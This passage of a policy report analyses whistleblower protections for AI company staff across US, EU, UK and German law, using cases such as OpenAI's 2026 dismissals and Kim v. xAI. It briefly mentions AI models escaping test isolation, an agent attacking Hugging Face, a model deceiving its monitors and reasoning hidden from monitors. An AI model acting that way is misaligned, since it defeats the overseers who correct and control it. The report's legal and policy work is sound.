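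If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to lead the health and labour committee. Bipartisan support should help the bill, but the new majority may prefer to put whistleblower protection into a broader AI law.

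### Securities law and companies that sell shares

Federal securities law already protects some AI company employees who report that their company misled investors, but not those who report only that it endangered the public. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. It covers employees of Google and Meta. Employees may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, and remedies for retaliation include reinstatement and back pay.

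Whistleblower protection depends on whose employees the law covers, as the early history of section 806 shows. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators complained that the Department of Labor's narrow readings of the section had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

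Securities law also covers private AI developers. A developer that sells shares to investors or staff commits fraud if it lies to them about something important. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects employees, including those at private companies, who report suspected securities violations to the SEC, and offers double back pay. An SEC rule also bars private companies from using contracts to impede such reports. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's confidentiality agreements, but no resulting action has become public, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

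A developer that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC, describing its business and risks. Section 806 applies once the company has registered securities or must file regular reports, which normally happens when the registration takes effect and the sale goes ahead, not at filing. An employee who reports a false safety claim in the draft only to her manager may therefore be unprotected, but Dodd-Frank can protect her if she reports it to the SEC.

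When an AI company goes public, it also makes more statements that employees can check. Suppose the company states in its prospectus that it has never lost control of a model, and an engineer has a log showing that it has. The engineer may be able to report securities fraud if a reasonable investor would consider the fact important, even if the incident was too minor for SB 53. But if the company honestly warned in its prospectus that its models might cause a catastrophe, an employee who agreed with the warning would have no securities violation to report, because investors were not deceived about the danger.

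### New York and the European Union

New York already protects workers who report dangerous practices, even legal ones. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers a practice that a worker reasonably believes breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A serious danger to one person can be enough. The section protects current employees, former employees and individual contractors. Before going to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, but she can skip this step if, for example, she reasonably fears that her supervisor would destroy evidence. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and, for wilful violations, punitive damages. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so workers in New York who report breaches of it from January 2027 will rely on section 740.

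The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people than any of the American laws. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. Protecting relatives is useful because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes of the San Francisco Bay Area, both spouses often work in the industry. If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the law presumes that the report contributed to it, and the employer must justify its action.

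The directive covers only breaches in listed fields of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act added breaches of that Act to the list from August 2026, as Longterm Wiki notes, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. For that year, someone who reported a breach of those duties could rely on the directive only if the breach fell within another listed field, such as product safety or data protection.

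The AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025, before this protection began. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the AI Office can investigate and fine model providers, so a report to the channel can lead directly to enforcement.

The European directive also protects whistleblowers who go public after reporting to an authority and receiving no appropriate response in time, usually within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority would not deal with the breach properly. No American law in the table expressly protects disclosure to the press. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the federal bill protect public disclosure under conditions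 similar to the directive's, so that workers have a lawful alternative when official channels fail.

The directive takes effect through the employment laws of member states, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but if her employer fired her, she would probably have to sue in California. It is uncertain whether a court there would treat a European regulator as a "government or law enforcement agency" under section 1102.5.

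### A contractor who red-teams models

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco hires a self-employed contractor to red-team an unreleased model. She gets it to provide expert help with a biological weapon. The company then releases the model with a transparency report stating that testers found no such failure. She tells the attorney general, and the company ends her contract.

SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees, but a contractor might legally count as one. California's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent business. A developer would have difficulty proving that risk assessment is outside its usual business, because SB 53 itself calls for large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risks. Some professional services and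 contracts between businesses are exempt from this test. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises developers to make sure their contractors comply with the new rules too, because the state defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies liable as joint employers.

The contractor therefore has a reasonable argument, but she would have to win it before a court considered whether the company had retaliated. Few people would want to rely on such an argument when deciding whether to report. If she did the same work in New York, section 740 would protect her without a dispute over her status, provided she had first tried to tell the company or had a recognised reason not to. In Paris, the directive would protect her if the false report also breached the AI Act.

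The federal bill would cover a contractor, but a false transparency report breaches California law rather than federal law. A contractor who discovers one would do better to report the danger of the model itself and the company's failure to deal with it. An unpaid volunteer who found the same problem would be in a weaker position. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that current statutes can exclude volunteers even when they are among the best placed to notice a danger.

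### An employee who fears a lawful risk

Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. Suppose that in June 2026 an engineer in California concludes that the environment for testing cyber capabilities is too weakly isolated and that a model will break out. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and she knows of no rule that requires stronger isolation.

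Section 1107.1 might protect a covered employee who reports that a model could escape, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that an escape posed a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Accurately predicting the attack on Hugging Face would probably not be enough, because that attack is not known to have injured anyone. She would have to explain how an escaped model could reach something like a hospital network or a power grid. An employee who is not covered has no protection under either California section for reporting the danger alone.

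Her best option may be to look for a breach of law connected to the danger. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. If the framework omits these risks, or the test environment lacks the isolation the framework promises, she can report a suspected breach, and section 1102.5 protects her whether or not she is a covered employee. A lawyer could help her find the relevant passage, but an engineer who has just noticed a flaw may not think to look for one.

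In New York, she could report the danger without finding a breach or predicting 50 casualties, but she would have to show a specific danger to health or safety. A danger only to another company's data would not be enough. The federal bill would also cover dangers to national security, which suits cyber risks better, but she would have to show that OpenAI had not responded appropriately.

In Europe, the directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers, but a serious risk that a company ignores may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions of breaches that are very likely to occur. She would have difficulty relying on the AI Act, however, because its duties apply to models placed on the European market, and OpenAI had not released the prototype that did most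 of the damage to Hugging Face.

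## Do insiders come forward, and does it expose violations?

AI company employees have raised safety concerns publicly many times since 2024, and several have lost their jobs or risked their savings. They have rarely shown that a company broke the law. Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety procedures usually broke no AI law, so its staff could report something worrying that was not a violation.

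### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused or later broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, objected in a letter to Sam Altman that the promise lasted for the rest of an employee's life. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed, according to Vox, the news site that first published its terms.

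Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement that the company made a condition of keeping vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and counted eight recent departures of people known for their safety concerns. After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the condition, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

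In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raised concerns about risks, to set up an anonymous reporting process, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it doesn't protect staff who go to the press.

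The exit agreements may have broken the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, but no authority has announced that they did. The letter described risks rather than violations. In August 2024, former employees alleged more specifically that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India too early and against its internal safety procedures. That would not have broken any AI law at the time, but the same disclosure today could be evidence of a breach of SB 53.

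### An engineer's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, one of the first employees of xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued the company and its new owner, SpaceX, in June 2026. He had joined xAI in April 2024, and co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him on 15 September 2025. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, allege in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that he repeatedly warned managers that Grok could help users make bombs or biological weapons and that it discriminated between racial groups. They allege that Ba replied that "AI safety is useless" and fired Kim in the week Kim planned to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

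Kim claims retaliation under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, so he must show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 did not yet exist when he complained, so his lawyers cite older rules in fields such as consumer protection and weapons control. xAI could reply that a fear of what Grok might one day tell a user is not a report of a violation.

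The most specific allegation about AI law comes from Kim's lawyers, who say that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing that EU law required, until Elon Musk intervened. If that is true, an outsider would have had little chance of discovering it. The public learned of the allegation only from a lawsuit ten months later. No ruling on Kim's claims had become public by early December 2026.

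### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. All three had warned colleagues that new model designs might reason for longer without writing down the steps, leaving human monitors less to read.

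Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest chronology. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

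| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

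OpenAI has given a broader and vaguer account. In a statement on 9 October, it referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, as reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the mailbox was not itself the problem.

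Both sides agree that OpenAI staff discussed work with Greenblatt on Signal and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. The two sides disagree about whether anyone disclosed confidential information. The researchers all deny it, Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters, and OpenAI has not published what it believes was disclosed.

No lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three had become public by early December. They generally have three years to bring a claim under section 1102.5. They would have to prove more than that OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy, because the law protects only reports of certain things to certain people. No known law forbids a model that writes down less of its reasoning, and a report to METR would not count as a report to a government agency. Their best argument may be that they told a manager about a specific and substantial danger from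 a catastrophic risk, a disclosure that SB 53 protects if they were covered employees.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three people it dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked for a reply by 13 November, but none has become public.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

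Although a Californian plaintiff need not prove pretext, in practice she needs much the same evidence, and the employer has most of it.

If Korbak sued, OpenAI could argue that a Signal chat with an evaluator was mishandling information, and he could argue that it was part of his job. A court would want to know what OpenAI had authorised and how it treated other employees who used Signal. Korbak's case would be stronger if they kept their jobs, but he would need discovery to find out whether they did. The disappearing messages could hurt both sides, since neither could use them to show what he had or had not disclosed. The timing is also ambiguous, because the three had criticised the company openly for months and OpenAI could cite that as proof that it tolerates dissent.

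Retaliation is easier to prove when an employer changes its explanation for a firing, because courts often treat the change as a sign that the real reason is something else. Kim alleges that Ba made and then withdrew a series of accusations while firing him. Korbak, by contrast, says that OpenAI put nothing in writing, so he has no detailed explanation to disprove.

OpenAI had been more specific in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong,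 but accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for keeping such details private.

Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed case. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, but the colleagues still have to decide whether to raise their own concerns.

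Korbak reports hearing from OpenAI staff who are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. In their open letter, the three researchers wrote that employees no longer knew "where they stand", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outsiders. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

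### Which cases exposed a breach?

In the disclosure most closely connected to a known incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, when run on the records of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The warnings therefore seem well founded, but they did not prevent the attack.

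| Case | What became public | Breach of a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Threats to vested equity | Possibly of an SEC rule; no public finding |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Fears about AI risks and a lack of safe ways to report them | No, a concern |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Worries about OpenAI's security | No, a concern |
| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | Objections to a product launch | No, a concern |
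| Kim v. xAI, June 2026 | Alleged neglect of safety and an attempt to avoid EU tests | Alleged; no known ruling |
| Monitoring warnings at OpenAI, 2026 | Executives heard that monitoring was inadequate | A concern that could help prove negligence |
| OpenAI dismissals, October 2026 | A dispute over outside contacts and less readable models | No, a concern |

None of these cases has led to a finding that a developer broke an AI safety law. The table leaves out any confidential employee reports to California's attorney general, and those are the most likely to allege a breach of SB 53.

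Many insiders have concerns. Wang estimated that the 1,386 people who signed a petition for slower AI development, including herself, made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading labs. But signing a petition with more than a thousand colleagues is much safer than giving an official the log of an unreported incident.

### Who exposes wrongdoing in other industries?

The best evidence on how often insiders expose breaches comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

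In later work, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered in normal times. They compared the frauds that came to light at former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, with those at other companies. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for old problems. The estimate suggests that most breaches stay hidden even in a field with mandatory audits, a specialist regulator and many potential informants.

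*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies whistleblowers themselves, using 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project and one by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. Many of their results are ranges because the sources did not always contain the information needed.

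| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
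| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Whistleblowers commonly worried that they would face retaliation (43–83% of cases), that colleagues and others would disapprove (47–77%), and that no one would act on the report (40–83%). Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17% to 30% of them.

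These figures describe only people who came forward and succeeded, so they cannot show what share of witnesses speak up. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by noting what the whistleblowers' colleagues did. They also warn that famous cases probably understate how often whistleblowers stay anonymous, since a named hero makes a better news story. With only 30 cases, one person moves each figure by more than three percentage points. The moral motives match those found in an earlier study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems.

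Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI. It should pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction, and sanctions should be high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. It should accept anonymous tips, protect its own computer systems and have enough staff to investigate. The government should forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. The remaining recommendations are publicity, efforts to build trust, and an advice service for people unsure whether they have seen a violation.

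Retaliation was frequent, so the case for protecting insiders is strong. The case for rewarding them comes mainly from other research, because only four of the 30 insiders used a legal process that could have led to a reward, and the researchers count two of those attempts as successful.

### Rewards and qui tam suits

The Dodd-Frank Act provides one of the two main ways American law pays informants. A person who gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC decides whether to bring the case. Informants may stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them.

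Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. The share of tips that were useful can't be calculated from these figures, because awards come years after the tips and two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's total. Critics argue that a staff of 30 to 50 is too small to sort through so many tips.

A qui tam suit gives the informant a larger role. The False Claims Act, a federal law from 1863, makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The informant who sues is called a relator. The case proceeds in four steps:

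1. The relator files the complaint under seal, so that the defendant does not see it, and gives the evidence to the Department of Justice.
2. The department investigates for at least 60 days, and often for years.
3. It takes over the case, leaves the relator to continue alone, or asks the court to dismiss it.
4. If the case succeeds, the relator normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery where the government took over and 25% to 30% where it did not.

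The Department of Justice reported record settlements and judgments of more than $6.8 billion under the Act in the 2025 financial year, most of it from qui tam cases. That total includes large judgments that the defendants have appealed, so the government may collect less. Most of the money comes from healthcare. Relators also filed a record 1,297 new suits.

Several studies suggest that such rewards work. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where qui tam suits are common, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis compared spending by Medicare, the insurance programme for older Americans, before and after whistleblower suits. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements saved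 Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further overbilling. He studied only successful suits, so the average suit probably saves less.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) compared companies newly exposed to rewarded whistleblowing by Dodd-Frank with companies that already faced it under state laws. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others.

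Rewards might also attract false tips or weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if officials can recognise them, and say the experimental evidence on moral motives is conflicting.

Qui tam also faces a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that relators exercise the power of federal officers without being appointed as the Constitution requires. Defenders reply that relators hold no office and that Congress has passed qui tam laws since 1789. Several federal appeals courts have upheld the False Claims Act, but three Supreme Court justices signalled in 2023 that they wanted to consider the question. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, heard the appeal in *Zafirov* in December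 2025. The appointments rule does not apply to state laws, so California could still use qui tam suits under its own False Claims Act if courts struck down the federal version.

### When could a false safety statement support a qui tam suit?

SB 53 has no qui tam provision, and lying to the public about safety does not in itself defraud the federal government. An AI company employee could use the False Claims Act only if the lie was connected to a payment of government money. Developers do sell to the government. In 2025, the Department of Defense gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

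Cybersecurity cases show how such a suit could work. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misled federal agencies about how well it met the security requirements in its contracts. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million over similar allegations. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into its products.

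Suppose a federal contract requires a developer to disclose every time it loses control of the model it supplies. The developer certifies that this has never happened, but an engineer has a log of three such incidents. She would have to show that the certification was false, that the developer knew this, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it mattered to the government's decision to pay.

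Knowledge may be easier to prove under the False Claims Act than under SB 53, because the Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A company that certified a clean record while choosing not to read its logs could be liable. Materiality may be harder to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that there is strong evidence a violation was not material if the government keeps paying after learning of it. Any agency that kept buying OpenAI's models after the attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to argue that loss of control matters to its purchases.

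The possible reward depends on what the government lost. If a concealed defect made a $10 million model worthless to the government, triple damages would be $30 million, and a whistleblower whose case the government took over could receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million. But in August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Triple damages on one such deal would be $3, and probably no one would risk a career for a share of the penalty, which is roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

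### How well does this evidence transfer to AI safety?

Medicare fraud leaves bills that investigators can compare with patients' records, and the overpayment gives the court a sum to divide between the government and the whistleblower. An AI safety breach may instead be a test that nobody ran or a warning that nobody followed up, and it may cost the government nothing. Some AI breaches do leave detailed records, such as the logs of an AI agent attacking another company. The evidence from fraud cases applies best to these breaches and to false statements made to investors or government customers.

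The potential rewards are also much smaller. A reward of 10% to 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year. Under the SEC's rules, a single $1 million penalty would earn no reward, because the sanction must exceed $1 million. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, a report has a 15% chance of leading to a penalty, so even a $300,000 reward would be worth $45,000 on average, less than one-fortieth of what Kokotajlo risked.

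Equity discourages reporting even when nobody retaliates. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if her disclosure cuts the company's value by 10%. If the company dismisses her, she normally also forfeits her unvested shares. But people who are already rich can better afford to lose a job. Kokotajlo's refusal, and the moral motives that Beri and Baker found, suggest that some insiders will report without a reward. For them, protection and confidence that an official will act may matter more than money.

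Anonymity protects informants less in a small field. Many clerks in a hospital may see the same pattern of false bills, whereas access records at an AI company may show that only five people opened a particular incident log. After the leak about Astra, OpenAI's investigators already suspected a particular recipient when they asked to see the researchers' phones. Of the four people who sought anonymity in Beri and Baker's famous cases, two later lost it. An informant can reduce the risk by sending officials only facts that many colleagues know, but those facts may be weaker evidence.

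Whistleblowing also tends to be slow. In the 19 cases where Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing wrongdoing, the wrongdoing had lasted a median of three years. Markus waited about seven years for his settlement. A report that leads to a penalty after seven years can still deter other companies, but by then the developer will have replaced the reported model many times.

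## Can unions enforce safety duties inside AI companies?

Unlike an employee who reports a breach alone, a trade union can question management on behalf of hundreds of members without saying who noticed the problem. It has income from members' dues, and it remains in the company after the member who raised the concern leaves.

| Union power | Possible use in AI safety | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
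| Demand information | Ask for incident logs or test results that affect members' work | Covers only matters on which the employer must bargain |
| Bargain | Write a promise to follow the safety framework into a contract | The employer can usually refuse to discuss it |
| File grievances | Take a breach of that contract to an arbitrator | The union must win the contract term first |
| Accompany inspectors | Show officials which records and staff matter | SB 53 provides for no inspections |
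| Fund lawyers | Advise members before they report, and pay for retaliation claims | Depends on membership and dues |
| Stop work | Delay a release or a project | The law protects strikes only for certain purposes |

A contract could let private people enforce a safety framework themselves, which they cannot do under SB 53. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could only complain publicly and hope that the attorney general acted. If OpenAI had agreed with a union not to use a model rated "High" widely inside the company without the safeguards in its framework, the union could have taken the company to arbitration. The arbitrator would have decided what the ambiguous table meant and could have asked for evidence of how widely staff used the model.

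### When American law protects collective action

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA) protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the US Supreme Court held that a company broke the law by firing seven workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, can order an employer to reinstate workers and pay their lost wages, but cannot impose fines.

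Whether the National Labor Relations Act protects workers who raise safety concerns depends partly on their purpose. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may appeal to legislators and the public, but only if the subject is reasonably connected to their interests as employees. The NLRB applied this limit in 2004 to nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. A Board majority found that the Act did not protect the nurses because they had acted for the residents and not for themselves. The Act probably would have protected them if they had complained that the heat made their own work harder.

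The same distinction applies to staff at AI companies. Employees who warn that a model could help someone build a weapon are acting for the public, while those who complain that short deadlines force testers to skip evaluations are also complaining about their own work. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had made both kinds of complaint. Their warnings about models that write down less of their reasoning concerned public safety, but their later request for clear rules on contact with outsiders concerned the conditions under which an employee can be fired. Charges must be filed with the NLRB within six months, so the deadline for these dismissals is about the start of April 2027.

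The NLRA also excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment to direct, assign or discipline others, and managers, who make and carry out company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court treated a university's professors as managers because they effectively decided its academic policies. An AI company could argue that researchers who write its safety framework or decide whether a model is safe to release are managers too. SB 53's whistleblower protections, by contrast, cover the staff responsible for catastrophic risk, however senior, but not most of their colleagues. An engineer with real influence over safety decisions may therefore have a whistleblower claim but no NLRA protection for striking.

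American employers must negotiate with a certified union only about wages, hours and other terms of employment. The union may propose any other lawful subject, but the employer can refuse to discuss it, and the union may not strike over it. Courts give companies wide freedom to decide what to sell and to whom, so a union probably could not force a company to negotiate over whether to release a model. Discipline for refusing a task, the size of a testing team and protection for people who talk to evaluators are much closer to ordinary employment terms.

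### What must an employer tell the union?

An American employer must give its workers' union the information needed to bargain and pursue grievances. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the employer said some of that information was confidential. Ten employees at a Michigan power plant had applied for six skilled jobs, and the company rejected all ten because of their scores on an aptitude test. Their union filed a grievance and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and each person's score. The company provided studies of the test's validity and anonymous scores. It also offered to give the questions and answers to a psychologist of the union's choice, but the union refused.

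The NLRB ordered the company to hand everything directly to the union, on condition that the union kept the tests secret. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Supreme Court rejected the order because it doubted that anyone could punish the union for breaking the condition, and a leak would have ruined the tests. The Court also let the company require each employee's consent before releasing a named score. It declined to rule that a union's interest in relevant information always outweighs other interests.

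A union that asked an AI developer for an incident log would have to show that the log was relevant to its members' employment. A log of a model deceiving its monitors might not be relevant unless the company had disciplined an engineer for missing the incident and the union needed the log to defend her. The company could then claim confidentiality, but under NLRB decisions it would have to prove a legitimate interest and offer some compromise. *Detroit Edison* suggests that an independent expert could read the log and tell the union what it needs to know. An evaluator such as METR could do this if both sides accepted it.

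Trade secrets have caused the same difficulty in factories. In 1978 a union at 3M asked for the names of the chemicals its members handled and for data on illness and deaths. The company refused, arguing among other things that the names might reveal trade secrets. The D.C. Circuit (1983) upheld an NLRB ruling that 3M must supply the information that was not a trade secret and bargain over access to the rest. Gevertz, in a law review note on the case, worried that this approach could restrict access to information and the scope of bargaining.

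Chemical workers gained a clearer right from a federal safety rule. The rule, described in OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1986), gave them and their chosen representatives access to trade secrets about hazardous chemicals. It also stopped companies from treating a chemical's identity as a trade secret if competitors could easily work it out by reverse engineering. No comparable rule gives AI company staff or their unions access to evaluation results.

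### British unions and German works councils

British law makes it easier to win recognition but narrows what the union may then negotiate. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order a ballot. Since 6 April 2026, the union has needed only a majority of the votes cast, according to the UK government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously, at least 40% of all the workers in the proposed group also had to vote in favour. In a group of 1,200, that meant at least 480 votes, whereas now 301 would be enough if 300 people voted against and the rest did not vote.

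The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits compulsory bargaining under this procedure to "pay, hours and holidays", unless both sides agree to discuss more. In *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), the Court of Appeal ruled for the union and rejected a narrow reading of these words. The airline, which had been forced to recognise the union, had argued that it need negotiate only limited aspects of pilots' rosters. Unlike rosters, though, the choice of military customers has no clear connection to hours.

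A recognised British union can request information if its negotiators would be materially impeded without it, but the 1992 Act limits this right to the subjects on which the union is recognised. The employer can withhold information it received in confidence, or information whose disclosure would harm national security or cause "substantial injury" to the business. Under section 182, it also does not have to produce original documents. A company could therefore answer a question about an incident with a short letter, without handing over the log.

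In Germany, employees can elect a works council, a body separate from any union, in almost any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Its members get paid time for their duties, and the employer must give them the documents they need. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the employer pays for the expert. The council must keep designated trade secrets confidential and may not call a strike.

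| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany (works council) |
|---|---|---|---|
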